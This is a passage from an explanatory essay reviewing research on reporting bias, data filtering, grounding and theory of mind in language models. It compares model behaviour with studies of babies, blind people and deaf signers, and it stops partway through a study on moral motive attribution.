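A language model does more than count phrases, so it might work out what writers leave unsaid. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They took US statistics on how often people do various things and compared them with how strongly the models predicted those actions after phrases such as "The person is". The models were more accurate than phrase counts for some everyday actions, including eating and blinking. But they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. For example, when prompted with a man turning on a tap, one version of GPT-2 continued with his blood spraying everywhere. Overall, the models' estimates were further from reality than the phrase counts.

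This kind of test has a weakness because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write. A model that expects "murdered" more often than "breathed" may be predicting text accurately while still representing breathing as more common. Any current chatbot will answer correctly if asked which happens more often. Less obvious frequencies are harder cases.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such frequencies directly, using ten large datasets on the US population that covered subjects such as health, drug use, income and arrests. For example, the researchers asked whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and compared how often a model answered yes with the share in a national survey. The models did poorly overall. But the researchers didn't check whether the errors were larger for things people write about too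 much or too little, so the models may simply not have learned the figures.

Models can also have trouble telling unusual events from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences, one describing an unusual event ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and the other an impossible one ("the car was given a parking ticket by the brake"). In the hardest pairs, where the impossible sentence used a related word, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. This is indirect evidence about reporting bias, since people seldom write either kind of sentence. It suggests that a base model may judge an unfamiliar kind of harm by which words usually go together rather than by whether the harm could happen.

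The most direct recent test used models that learn from captioned images. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, described where visible things were in relation to each other. Captions also seldom counted things, mentioned what was absent, or described what happened before or after. On questions about these things, openly available models scored 54 points below people on average. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages didn't solve the problem. Performance improved when people were asked to write down the information they normally omit and models were trained on the result.

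Kamath and colleagues found similar omissions in captions written by AI models, so replacing human writing with machine writing doesn't automatically restore what people left out.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) reported that people mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour. Yet *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large models trained only on text could overcome some of this bias. One way to reconcile the results is that a larger model can work out the colour of a banana from passages about ripening, paint and lemons, but can't learn from other text how many people were behind a particular field.

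People probably take ordinary kindness for granted and so seldom write about it. But Gordon and Van Durme point out that people reveal what they take for granted when something unexpected happens. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes usually hurt people. Similarly, "he didn't even thank her" implies that people usually say thank you, so a model can learn about courtesy from complaints about rudeness. When Shwartz and Choi used such sentences to try to improve their models' predictions, the predictions usually got worse, partly because the models handled negation badly. Today's models understand text far better, but even a model that understood it perfectly would learn from such a complaint only that thanking is normal, not whether people do it 70% or 99% of the time.

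### Whose writing the filters keep

Developers add their own bias when they decide which pages are good enough to train on. The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, favoured web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by users of the website Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of this filter to articles from American high-school newspapers. It tended to score articles higher if they came from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The researchers concluded that such filtering favours text by "a narrow, powerful sector of society". They also cite a finding that filtering too aggressively with this method made models worse at later tasks.

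A filter like this could narrow a model's concept of harm without removing anything about violence. People with money seldom write about a landlord who turns off the heating to make a tenant leave, and the tenants who could describe it may write in a style that the filter scores low.

Toxicity filters, which remove abusive language, can't easily separate a bully's insults from a victim's account that quotes them. If they remove both, the model loses some of the best evidence of what everyday cruelty sounds like and how it feels to the victim. If they keep both, the model gets more practice at predicting insults. Developers can also filter text to try to change a model's goals, but these side effects arise even when they only want cleaner data.

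GPT-3's filter is now old, and developers use many other methods. Gururangan and colleagues are surely right to argue that every quality filter depends on somebody's idea of good writing, but we can't tell from that whose writing a particular filter favours today. High-level disclosures like Anthropic's give outsiders little evidence about this.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Published writing might also make people look more sensible than they are, because writers and editors remove mistakes. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) suggest this as one possible cause of an error they found in models' predictions.

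One study used 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had faced. Someone might choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a person who maximises expected value takes it, but many people prefer the certain $40. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions about people had been.

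In a second experiment, models saw which set of sweets somebody had picked and judged how much that person liked a particular sweet. People make this judgment as if others choose rationally, and GPT-4o did the same. Its ranking of 47 such choices correlated with people's at 0.97. The models seem to share people's assumptions about each other, including some that are wrong. But Liu, Geng and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles, so they couldn't show that people make the same error.

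Edited text may not be the cause. If text had taught GPT-4o that people maximise expected value, its answers should reflect this even without step-by-step reasoning. But without that reasoning, the correlation between its answers and expected value fell to 0.28. The model may have worked out the best choice and then assumed that a person would make it.

Post-training could cause some errors of this kind. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining, where players bluff and retaliate. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Much of the less admirable side of human behaviour evidently does survive in the text, and post-training makes models worse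 at anticipating it. But on simple gambles the post-trained versions were the better predictors about twice as often as the base models, so post-training probably doesn't explain what Liu, Geng and colleagues found.

A similar error appears in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If everyone reasons this way, the best choice becomes 22, and so on down to 0. In an earlier experiment with groups of 18, first-year students picked 29 on average, so a number around 19 would have won. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had models play this and other versions of the game. Most picked lower numbers than people had, though a small Llama model did not. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People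 Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost by playing "too smart". The Daily Star reported in *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* that the published study included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.

Other recent work addresses the different question of what models themselves choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models choose almost rationally between gambles. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger models' answers were more human-like on questions about preferences but often rational on questions about beliefs. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that 12 models, like people, were more likely to buy the premium version of a product when the purchase was a treat. But treats usually make people care more about quality and less about price, and both changes appeared in only 26% of the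 combinations of model and situation tested for them.

For value learning, the predictions matter more. A model that predicts people will choose rationally will misread their mistakes as preferences. If someone keeps gambling and losing, it may infer that they like losing money. Overestimating people's good sense might also make a model slow to suspect malice.

### What writing adds

Selection leaves a great deal out of text, but text also includes things an observer would miss. A camera on the bus would show the woman standing up and the man sitting down. Only the woman can report that she also wanted to get away from the boys. People write about such motives in diaries, apologies and letters to advice columns, and novelists describe mixed motives at length. A child may witness two or three serious betrayals while growing up, but a model reads about thousands, often with an account of what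 each person believed at the time and regretted afterwards.

These accounts have their own bias, because people give reasons that make them look good and sometimes don't know their real reasons. But text often contains the other side's version as well, and a model can learn what self-justification sounds like by comparing the two.

A child's surroundings are selected too. Parents choose the neighbourhood, keep some relatives away and argue after bedtime. Wolves are far more common in the stories they read aloud than in the child's life. A girl from a gentle home may know less about cruelty than a model does. But she sees a few lives continuously, including the afternoons when nothing worth writing about happens. She can see how often her father is patient, while a reader is more likely to hear about a day when he was impatient.

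Reporting bias can even help a model learn what people value. Newspapers cover stabbings because people think stabbings are serious, so the coverage is evidence of people's values. But omissions are ambiguous. People seldom mention a scratch on a stranger's arm because they don't care about it, and they seldom mention that a parent fed a child because they take it for granted. A model that treated both omissions alike would badly underrate being fed. It can distinguish them by what people write when the usual thing doesn't happen. A child going hungry can make the front page, while nobody complains that a stranger has no scratch. This evidence is missing when the people who suffer don't write and nobody who does write notices them.

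## How far language can replace the senses

The dispute over grounding is partly about how much a learner can find out from words about what other people see, hear and feel. Researchers have looked for evidence by studying people who have never had one of the senses and by comparing models' concepts directly with people's.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who is told that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while believing that "yellow" describes how the flowers feel.

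Locke underestimated how much people can learn from language. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl born blind who knew at four that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes (recounted in Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). Many adults born blind know that red is closer to orange than to green, that a stare lasts longer than a peek, and that a flash is intense while a glow is faint and steady. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, concludes that people can understand colour in a purely abstract way. If so, much of the meaning of "red" can come from its relations to other ideas, as with "treaty", Piantadosi and Hill's example.

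Language even passes on some associations that seem purely sensory. Sighted people tend to think red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age think so too, but less strongly.

Blind and sighted people differ more in their knowledge of details, such as the colours of animals. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour, and the researchers compared how often each group put the same two animals together. The groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants made piles of white animals or pink animals, for example,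 while blind participants' colour piles showed no such pattern. When participants ordered the animals by size, the two groups' average orders were nearly identical, but individual blind participants agreed with a separate sighted group only 50% on average, compared with 81% for sighted participants.

The result for colour is surprising because colour was the easiest of the three qualities to describe. Sighted participants used fewer words for it than for shape or texture, and agreed more on which ones. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that bats are mammals that fly can infer that they have fur and wings, but a flamingo's way of life gives little reason to guess that it is pink.

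Hauptman and colleagues tested this kind of inference on manufactured objects by asking 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 things would have. Many colours are useful in a fairy tale book, for example, but not in an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with a sighted group's average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. Blind participants often explained their answers by the maker's goals, such as catching a child's attention.

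General knowledge predicts some details of harm but not others. A learner who knows what heat does to skin can infer that a burn is serious. But a learner has to feel or hear about a paper cut to know that it stings far more than its size suggests, so this detail is closer to the flamingo's colour. On this evidence, a learner who lacks a sense is likely to miss some details of a concept, mainly those that general knowledge doesn't predict.

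### Knowing a colour without using it

Blind people sometimes know a visual fact but don't use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. This makes sense, because knowing that a banana is yellow doesn't help a blind person find one.

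Blind and sighted people also differ in what comes to mind. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that when listing the features of animals, blind people mentioned fewer sensory ones than sighted people did. The two groups gestured equally often for objects they could handle, but blind people gestured less for animals and for objects too large to handle. The gap therefore seems to depend on what each group has experienced.

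Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau (2026), in *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, reanalysed recordings of 22 blind and 26 sighted Italian speakers who spent a minute describing each word they were given. Sighted people moved between ideas less predictably when describing emotions such as jealousy than when describing animals and vegetables. Blind people showed no such general difference, and their movement between ideas was especially unpredictable for "penguin". This would fit the idea that blind people learn many concrete words largely through talk, as everyone learns abstract ones.

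However, the measure is doubtful. As the paper describes it, a step from one idea to the next counts as large if it is at least as big as the median step in the same list. About half the steps in any list therefore count as large, whatever the person says. An earlier analysis of the same recordings used another method and also found that blind people treated the two kinds of word more alike, so the conclusion may still be right.

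### Why a blind person is not a text learner

A blind child still handles fruit, hears dogs, falls over and gets comforted, while a text-trained model starts with no senses. *Haptic Compensation* describes touch as supplying some of what sight would have added to blind people's concepts. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, regions at the back of the brain that normally serve vision respond to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for understanding it. So blind people's success in forming concepts without sight doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

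Blind people's mistakes about colour don't show that text is inadequate, because a model reads far more than anyone hears. In research that Hauptman and colleagues summarise, only half of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. GPT-4 can name the colours of aardvarks and axolotls. A model can therefore know more facts about colour than blind people do, even though it has none of their senses.

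Hauptman and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how many colours things have. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of individual blind and sighted people. On the differences within matched pairs, such as the storybook and the manual, GPT-4 agreed more with blind people (0.60) than with sighted people (0.23). This would be expected if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned from language, although 30 pairs are too few to settle it. When asked about the manual, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", as a sighted person might. A model's account of how it reached an answer can therefore come from the people whose writing it learned from.

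For the concept of harm, the closest human comparison to a learner without feelings would be someone born unable to feel pain. Blind people feel pain, so their understanding of injury is little evidence of what such a learner would miss.

### Asking models to rate words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words, using existing human ratings of 18 qualities. Seven of the qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, aren't directly about the senses or movement. Six are about how much people experience something through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body. The other five are about how much people experience it by moving a part of the body, such as a hand or the torso.

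The models agreed with people most on the non-sensory qualities, less on the senses and generally least on movement. For ratings of how good or bad things are, the correlation between GPT-4 and people was 0.93. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

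The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are all long out of date. Even then, they differed greatly, which the overall pattern doesn't show. GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement, and it did about as well as another person on 13 of the 18 qualities, including sensations inside the body, probably the quality closest to pain.

Newer models have largely closed the gap with people in rating the sensory qualities of words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings of sensory qualities correlated with people's at 0.87 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.88. Their ratings of how strongly a word relates to one's own movement correlated with people's at only 0.39 and 0.12, respectively.

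Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is hard for models either because people seldom describe it or because understanding it depends more on having a body. The newer results don't fit either explanation well. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model trained on text, scored 0.53 on movement. If a small model can learn that much from text, the leading models may have the knowledge but interpret the question differently from people.

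These results are evidence against the claim that models' concepts are thin, but not against the claim that they are word-bound. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experienced things by touch or movement, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience them, which a learner could answer entirely from what people have written.

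### What comes to mind unprompted

Chlapanis and colleagues also ran a task that let the models choose which qualities to consider, whereas in a rating task the researcher chooses. They gave the same 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each noun. The instructions included an example, "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A separate model sorted the responses into the four categories these answers illustrate: things the senses can detect, relations between people, feelings and other inner states, and word associations.

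The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier study of people.

| | Feelings and inner states | Word associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The last column shows how strongly models and people correlate in which words they gave each kind of answer for, averaged over the four categories. Suppose people list feelings for "grief" but not for "theory", and a model does the reverse. Its total share of feelings could match theirs exactly, but the correlation would be negative. The ceiling estimates how well two separate groups of people would agree.

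Llama 3.1 70B did best of the 21 models, with a correlation of 0.375. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A second experiment, in which models gave five clues so that a partner could guess a word, produced a similar result. On 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92.

Agreement was much closer on ratings, where the best model reached 0.76 against a ceiling of 0.87. The gap between the tasks remained even on the 93 nouns used in both, where the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

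A model may rate "betrayal" as highly emotional when asked, yet list "treason" and "Judas" when the prompt doesn't mention emotion. Similarly, the blind participants knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort fruit by colour. The model's concept is detailed enough to include emotion, but the model lists related words more readily than feelings, as one would expect of a concept tied to words.

The split could matter when a model acts on its own. A model planning redundancies might accurately predict how a dismissed worker will feel if asked, but otherwise its plan may cover only notice periods and severance pay. The model would then have the concept without fully using it. However, Chlapanis and colleagues measured lists of words, and plans may not have the same gaps.

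They also looked inside two small Gemma 3 models with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into simpler components. For most qualities, they found a component whose activity tracked people's ratings with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, even while the model was preparing to list properties. In the smaller model, artificially strengthening a component linked to inner states raised the share of answers about those states by 9.4 percentage points. The models therefore seem to contain the relevant information even when they leave feelings out of their answers. The components also responded to unrelated words, so this evidence is only exploratory.

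### Concepts or habits of answering

People and models might share a concept and still have different habits when they list things. Chlapanis and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation on the three models in the table:

- *Too few answers.* Models might give the obvious associations first and reach feelings later. Asking for 12 properties raised Claude Opus 4.6's correlation to 0.35, but only 16.5% of its answers were about inner states.
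- *Trying to be correct.* Telling models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised two of the three correlations, to at most 0.34.
- *An impersonal manner.* Telling models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing lowered all three correlations, to between 0.16 and 0.24.

Post-training may also account for some of the gap between the models and the human ceiling, by changing how the models answer. In a matched comparison, the base version of Qwen3 8B reached 0.45 and the post-trained version 0.36. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 0.41 and 0.37. Both base models also mentioned inner states more often. But they remained far from the human ceiling and still gave too many word associations.

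Even so, the ceiling of 0.97 makes the gap look larger than it probably is. The people in the first experiment responded to German words, but the models got English translations. The original researchers sorted the people's answers, while a model sorted the models' answers. Such sorting leaves room for judgement, since two of the paper's authors agreed on only 69% of the answers they both sorted. Using their labels instead of the sorting model's barely changed the correlations, but neither they nor the sorting model had sorted the original German answers. A fairer ceiling would come from new English-speaking participants whose answers went through the same procedure as the models'.

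The second experiment avoids the translation problem, but participants had instructions not to list whatever came to mind, so it doesn't test spontaneous association. The models also fell short on concrete words, where the best reached 0.53 against a ceiling of 0.92. This is probably because they choose different clues from people or because the sorting adds error, rather than because they have a poor grasp of ordinary objects. The drop from concrete to abstract words is better evidence that something is different about abstract concepts, and it is much smaller than the headline gap.

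Retraining experiments also suggest that the form of the question matters. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. They then measured how closely the model agreed with people about which words are similar. Agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of scores for particular words.

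But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory questions and answers instead, its ratings hardly improved. If training had enriched the model's concepts, the benefit should have appeared no matter how the researchers asked. The model may mainly have learned to express what it already knew on the human rating scale, although the question-and-answer training could also have been less effective.

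Listing tasks thus measure both concepts and habits. They moderately support the claim that models' abstract concepts are tied to words, but a correlation of 0.38 doesn't mean a model has only 38% of the human concept of justice.

### Whether pictures help

If missing senses explain the differences, training on images should reduce them. Xu and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's, and the improvement was largest on qualities related to vision. How strongly a quality relates to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement, and 26% in a similar comparison between Gemini and PaLM 2.

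The newer model in each pair differed in many ways besides its exposure to images, so other changes could have caused the improvement. Researchers also disagree on how to classify GPT-4. Xu and colleagues counted it as a model that had learned from images, while Hauptman and colleagues used a version from about the same time as an example of a model trained only on text.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* by pairing each text model with an image-trained model built from it. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Across four pairs, training on images raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

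Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 30 models in the study, scored 69% overall, compared with 86% for people. It outscored people on hearing, touch, taste and smell, by 92% to 88%, but scored lower on vision, by 60% to 85%, even though developers had done more to add vision than any other sense. Many of the visual questions required imagining a change, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after someone rotates it, which takes more than knowing what a 7 looks like. These models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at such questions. The scores on the other senses still show that text can teach a model a great deal about textures and tastes it has never experienced.

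Chlapanis and colleagues found no benefit from images either. They compared two Qwen3 text models with versions that also accept images, and the text models agreed with people slightly more on both the listing and rating tasks. The versions may also have differed in other training, so this doesn't show that images reduce agreement.

All these comparisons used models trained largely on still pictures and text, so they don't rule out a larger benefit from acting in the world. Pictures are also limited in what they can convey about pain. A photograph can show a burn and the injured person's face, but it can't supply the feeling, which is part of the concept according to grounded cognition.

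## How models understand agents and intentions

Babies can work out what other people intend by watching them move and comparing those movements with their own. A model trained only on text has to rely on what people wrote about one another.

### What babies learn by acting

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed six- and nine-month-old babies a hand reaching for and grasping one of two toys, until the babies lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either in a new direction for the same toy or in the old direction for the other one. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that researchers time how long babies look because babies tend to look longer when something breaks an expectation.

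Woodward's babies looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though the hand moved exactly as before. They had apparently understood the reach as aimed at a toy, not just as a movement to the left. They showed no such pattern when a rod, rather than a hand, touched the toy. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reviews later studies which found that babies also look ahead to the toy they expect the hand to take. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* points out that the usual interpretation assumes a goal babies notice during the repeated reaches still guides what they expect once the scene has changed.

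Three-month-olds can't yet grasp things well. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave some of them mittens covered in Velcro, so that toys stuck to their hands when they swiped at them. After a few minutes, the babies watched a person in a mitten reach for toys as in Woodward's experiment, and they too looked longer when the hand went for the other toy. Babies who watched before wearing the mittens did not. Picking up toys had changed how the babies saw someone else's reaching, but they had also seen the mittens pick up toys, so some of the effect may have come from looking.

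Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks controlled for this better in 2008. One-year-olds will often follow the head turn of a blindfolded adult, as if the adult could see. Meltzoff and Brooks gave some of them an opaque blindfold to wear and others a blindfold with a window in it. Those who had worn the opaque one were then less likely to follow a blindfolded adult's head turn. The researchers also gave 18-month-olds a blindfold that looked solid but could be seen through, and these children became more likely to follow the adult. All the children saw an adult in a blindfold, so the difference must have come from what they had learned about blindfolds by wearing one.

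These experiments are strong evidence that babies use their own actions and perceptions to understand other people's. They don't rule out other ways of learning the same things. An older child could learn from one sentence that a blindfold is see-through, though a baby couldn't understand that sentence.

### What deaf people learned from language

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists usually test it with stories about false beliefs, such as one in which Teo looks for the dog's pills in a tin because he doesn't know that Ines has moved them. Most hearing children start to pass such tests at about four or five.

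In 2007 Brenda Schick and her colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with deaf parents, who had seen fluent signing from birth, did as well as hearing children. Those with hearing parents, who often learn language late, lagged behind, even on tests that required little language. Children's vocabulary and their understanding of sentences that describe someone's thoughts, such as "She thinks the pills are in the tin", each independently predicted success.

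Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language when schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The early version had few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that people who had grown up with this version still did badly on a false-belief test as adults, while younger signers, who had learned a richer version, did well. In the two years after the first test, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and they improved on the test too. The groups were small, but decades of living among people had not been enough for these adults to do well on the test at first.

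People who think concepts need experience can cite the mitten findings, while people who think text is enough can cite the findings about signers. The two are compatible because they concern different abilities. Babies learn about goals and seeing partly through their own bodies, before they have much language. Understanding that someone can be wrong about the facts seems to depend heavily on language, perhaps because a belief is harder to notice than someone reaching for something. If the same were true of models, they would be good at following beliefs and weaker at working out who can see what. But the signers also had a lifetime of experience, so their case can't show what language does by itself.

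### Tests that models failed and then passed

Early research on models is now mainly of historical interest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, responded by testing models on slightly altered versions of such stories. In one original story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate.

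De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with changes like Ullman's and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models now passed most of them, especially when they reasoned before answering. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, and corrected this only when asked why.

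Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of change. In one example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, where anyone who comes back into the room can see it. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models find these changes hard because a reader has to picture the scene to see why they matter. There were only 14 items, and newer models may get them right. Reasoning doesn't always help, since *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long deliberation on theory of mind tasks was associated with failure and that moderate amounts worked best.

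In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They adapted illustrated stories that psychologists use with children, producing 591 stories with questions at several points in each. A model got credit for a story only if it answered every question correctly. For some stories the model needed only the text, while for others it also had to look at a picture.

| Stories answered correctly | People | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
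|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, all stories | 76% | 93% | 87% |
| Words only, stories about intention | 67% | 90% | 76% |
| Picture needed, all stories | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| Picture needed, stories about intention | 40% | 27% | 24% |

The models did better than people on the written stories, but worse on questions about intention that required the picture. The human scores are only approximate, because people answered only part of the test and, according to Chen and colleagues, adults sometimes overthought the stories or missed details.

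In one story from the original children's test, Marie asks her father for the big cookie. There is a big one on a high shelf, but from where he stands he can see only a small one and a medium one, so he will pack the medium one. Most of the models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the biggest. When Chen and colleagues told them that he had packed the medium one and asked why, they said the big one might be too large for a snack, not that he couldn't see it.

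The mistakes about the flower and the cookie both concern what someone can see, as we would expect from the evidence on babies. But they could also occur because models still read pictures imperfectly. A model that misjudges where the shelf is will give the wrong answer even if it understands people well.

Models do much better when a text spells out who sees what. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. A model could move objects and send people in and out of rooms, and each character knew only what happened while they were present. For example, to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it isn't, a model has to let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.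 GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, though people's results varied less between settings such as a hospital and a wedding.

Every model was better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is a weak one. The human participants showed the same difference, probably because producing a false belief requires hiding something, which takes more planning. Nothing in the result suggests that the models were reluctant to deceive.

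GPT-5 also avoids a mistake that people make. Adults who know where an object is let this influence their estimate of where somebody else will look for it. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object to be, regardless of what information it had about the actual location. A model can therefore do better than people at a task by differing from them, which is one reason a high score doesn't show that it understands others as people do.

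### How models keep beliefs and facts apart

Researchers have also looked inside models as they process false-belief stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who trained probes on two small models. The probes could separately identify where a character thought an object was and where it really was. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), models keep belief and reality separate by routing information differently through one shared internal slot, which they reuse for beliefs about beliefs.

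The machinery that language models use for theory-of-mind tasks may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, traced how a 14-billion-parameter model reached its answers. One group of components detected when a representation no longer matched the world, and another retrieved the answer. The mismatch detectors also contributed in stories about out-of-date photographs and in tasks without a story.

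That makes the models' success less special but still real, since a false belief is a representation that no longer matches the world. The important difference is that Teo, unlike a photograph, acts on his belief by giving the dog a mint. To understand him, a model has to connect what he believes with what he wants and does. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also have machinery specific to beliefs.

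### The doctor who reported a colleague

In most of these tests, the story establishes what the character believes or wants. This is rarely so clear in everyday life, where an observer has to decide how much an act reflects duty, kindness, ambition or spite. In September 2026, Wu and Dreher compared people with models on a case of this kind in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*.

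In the study's scenario, a hospital doctor called Schmitt bills an insurer for treatment that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In different versions, Bauer either does nothing or tells the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives on a scale from 1 to 6, with three statements each on duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and a wish to harm, humiliate or embarrass others. They also rated 16 character traits, such as honesty and courage.

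The human ratings came from two samples, of 125 and 742 people, in an earlier German project. Wu and Dreher gave the same material to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model responded to each version of the story 200 times per sample, each time in the role of a person whose age, gender and student status fitted that sample.

The models ranked Bauer's character across the four versions much as people did. In the comparison with the smaller sample, the correlations between the models' average ratings and people's were at least 0.90. These are limited evidence of agreement because each correlation compares only four averages. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated Bauer's character the same whether Bauer stayed silent or went to the press, while people rated the two differently.

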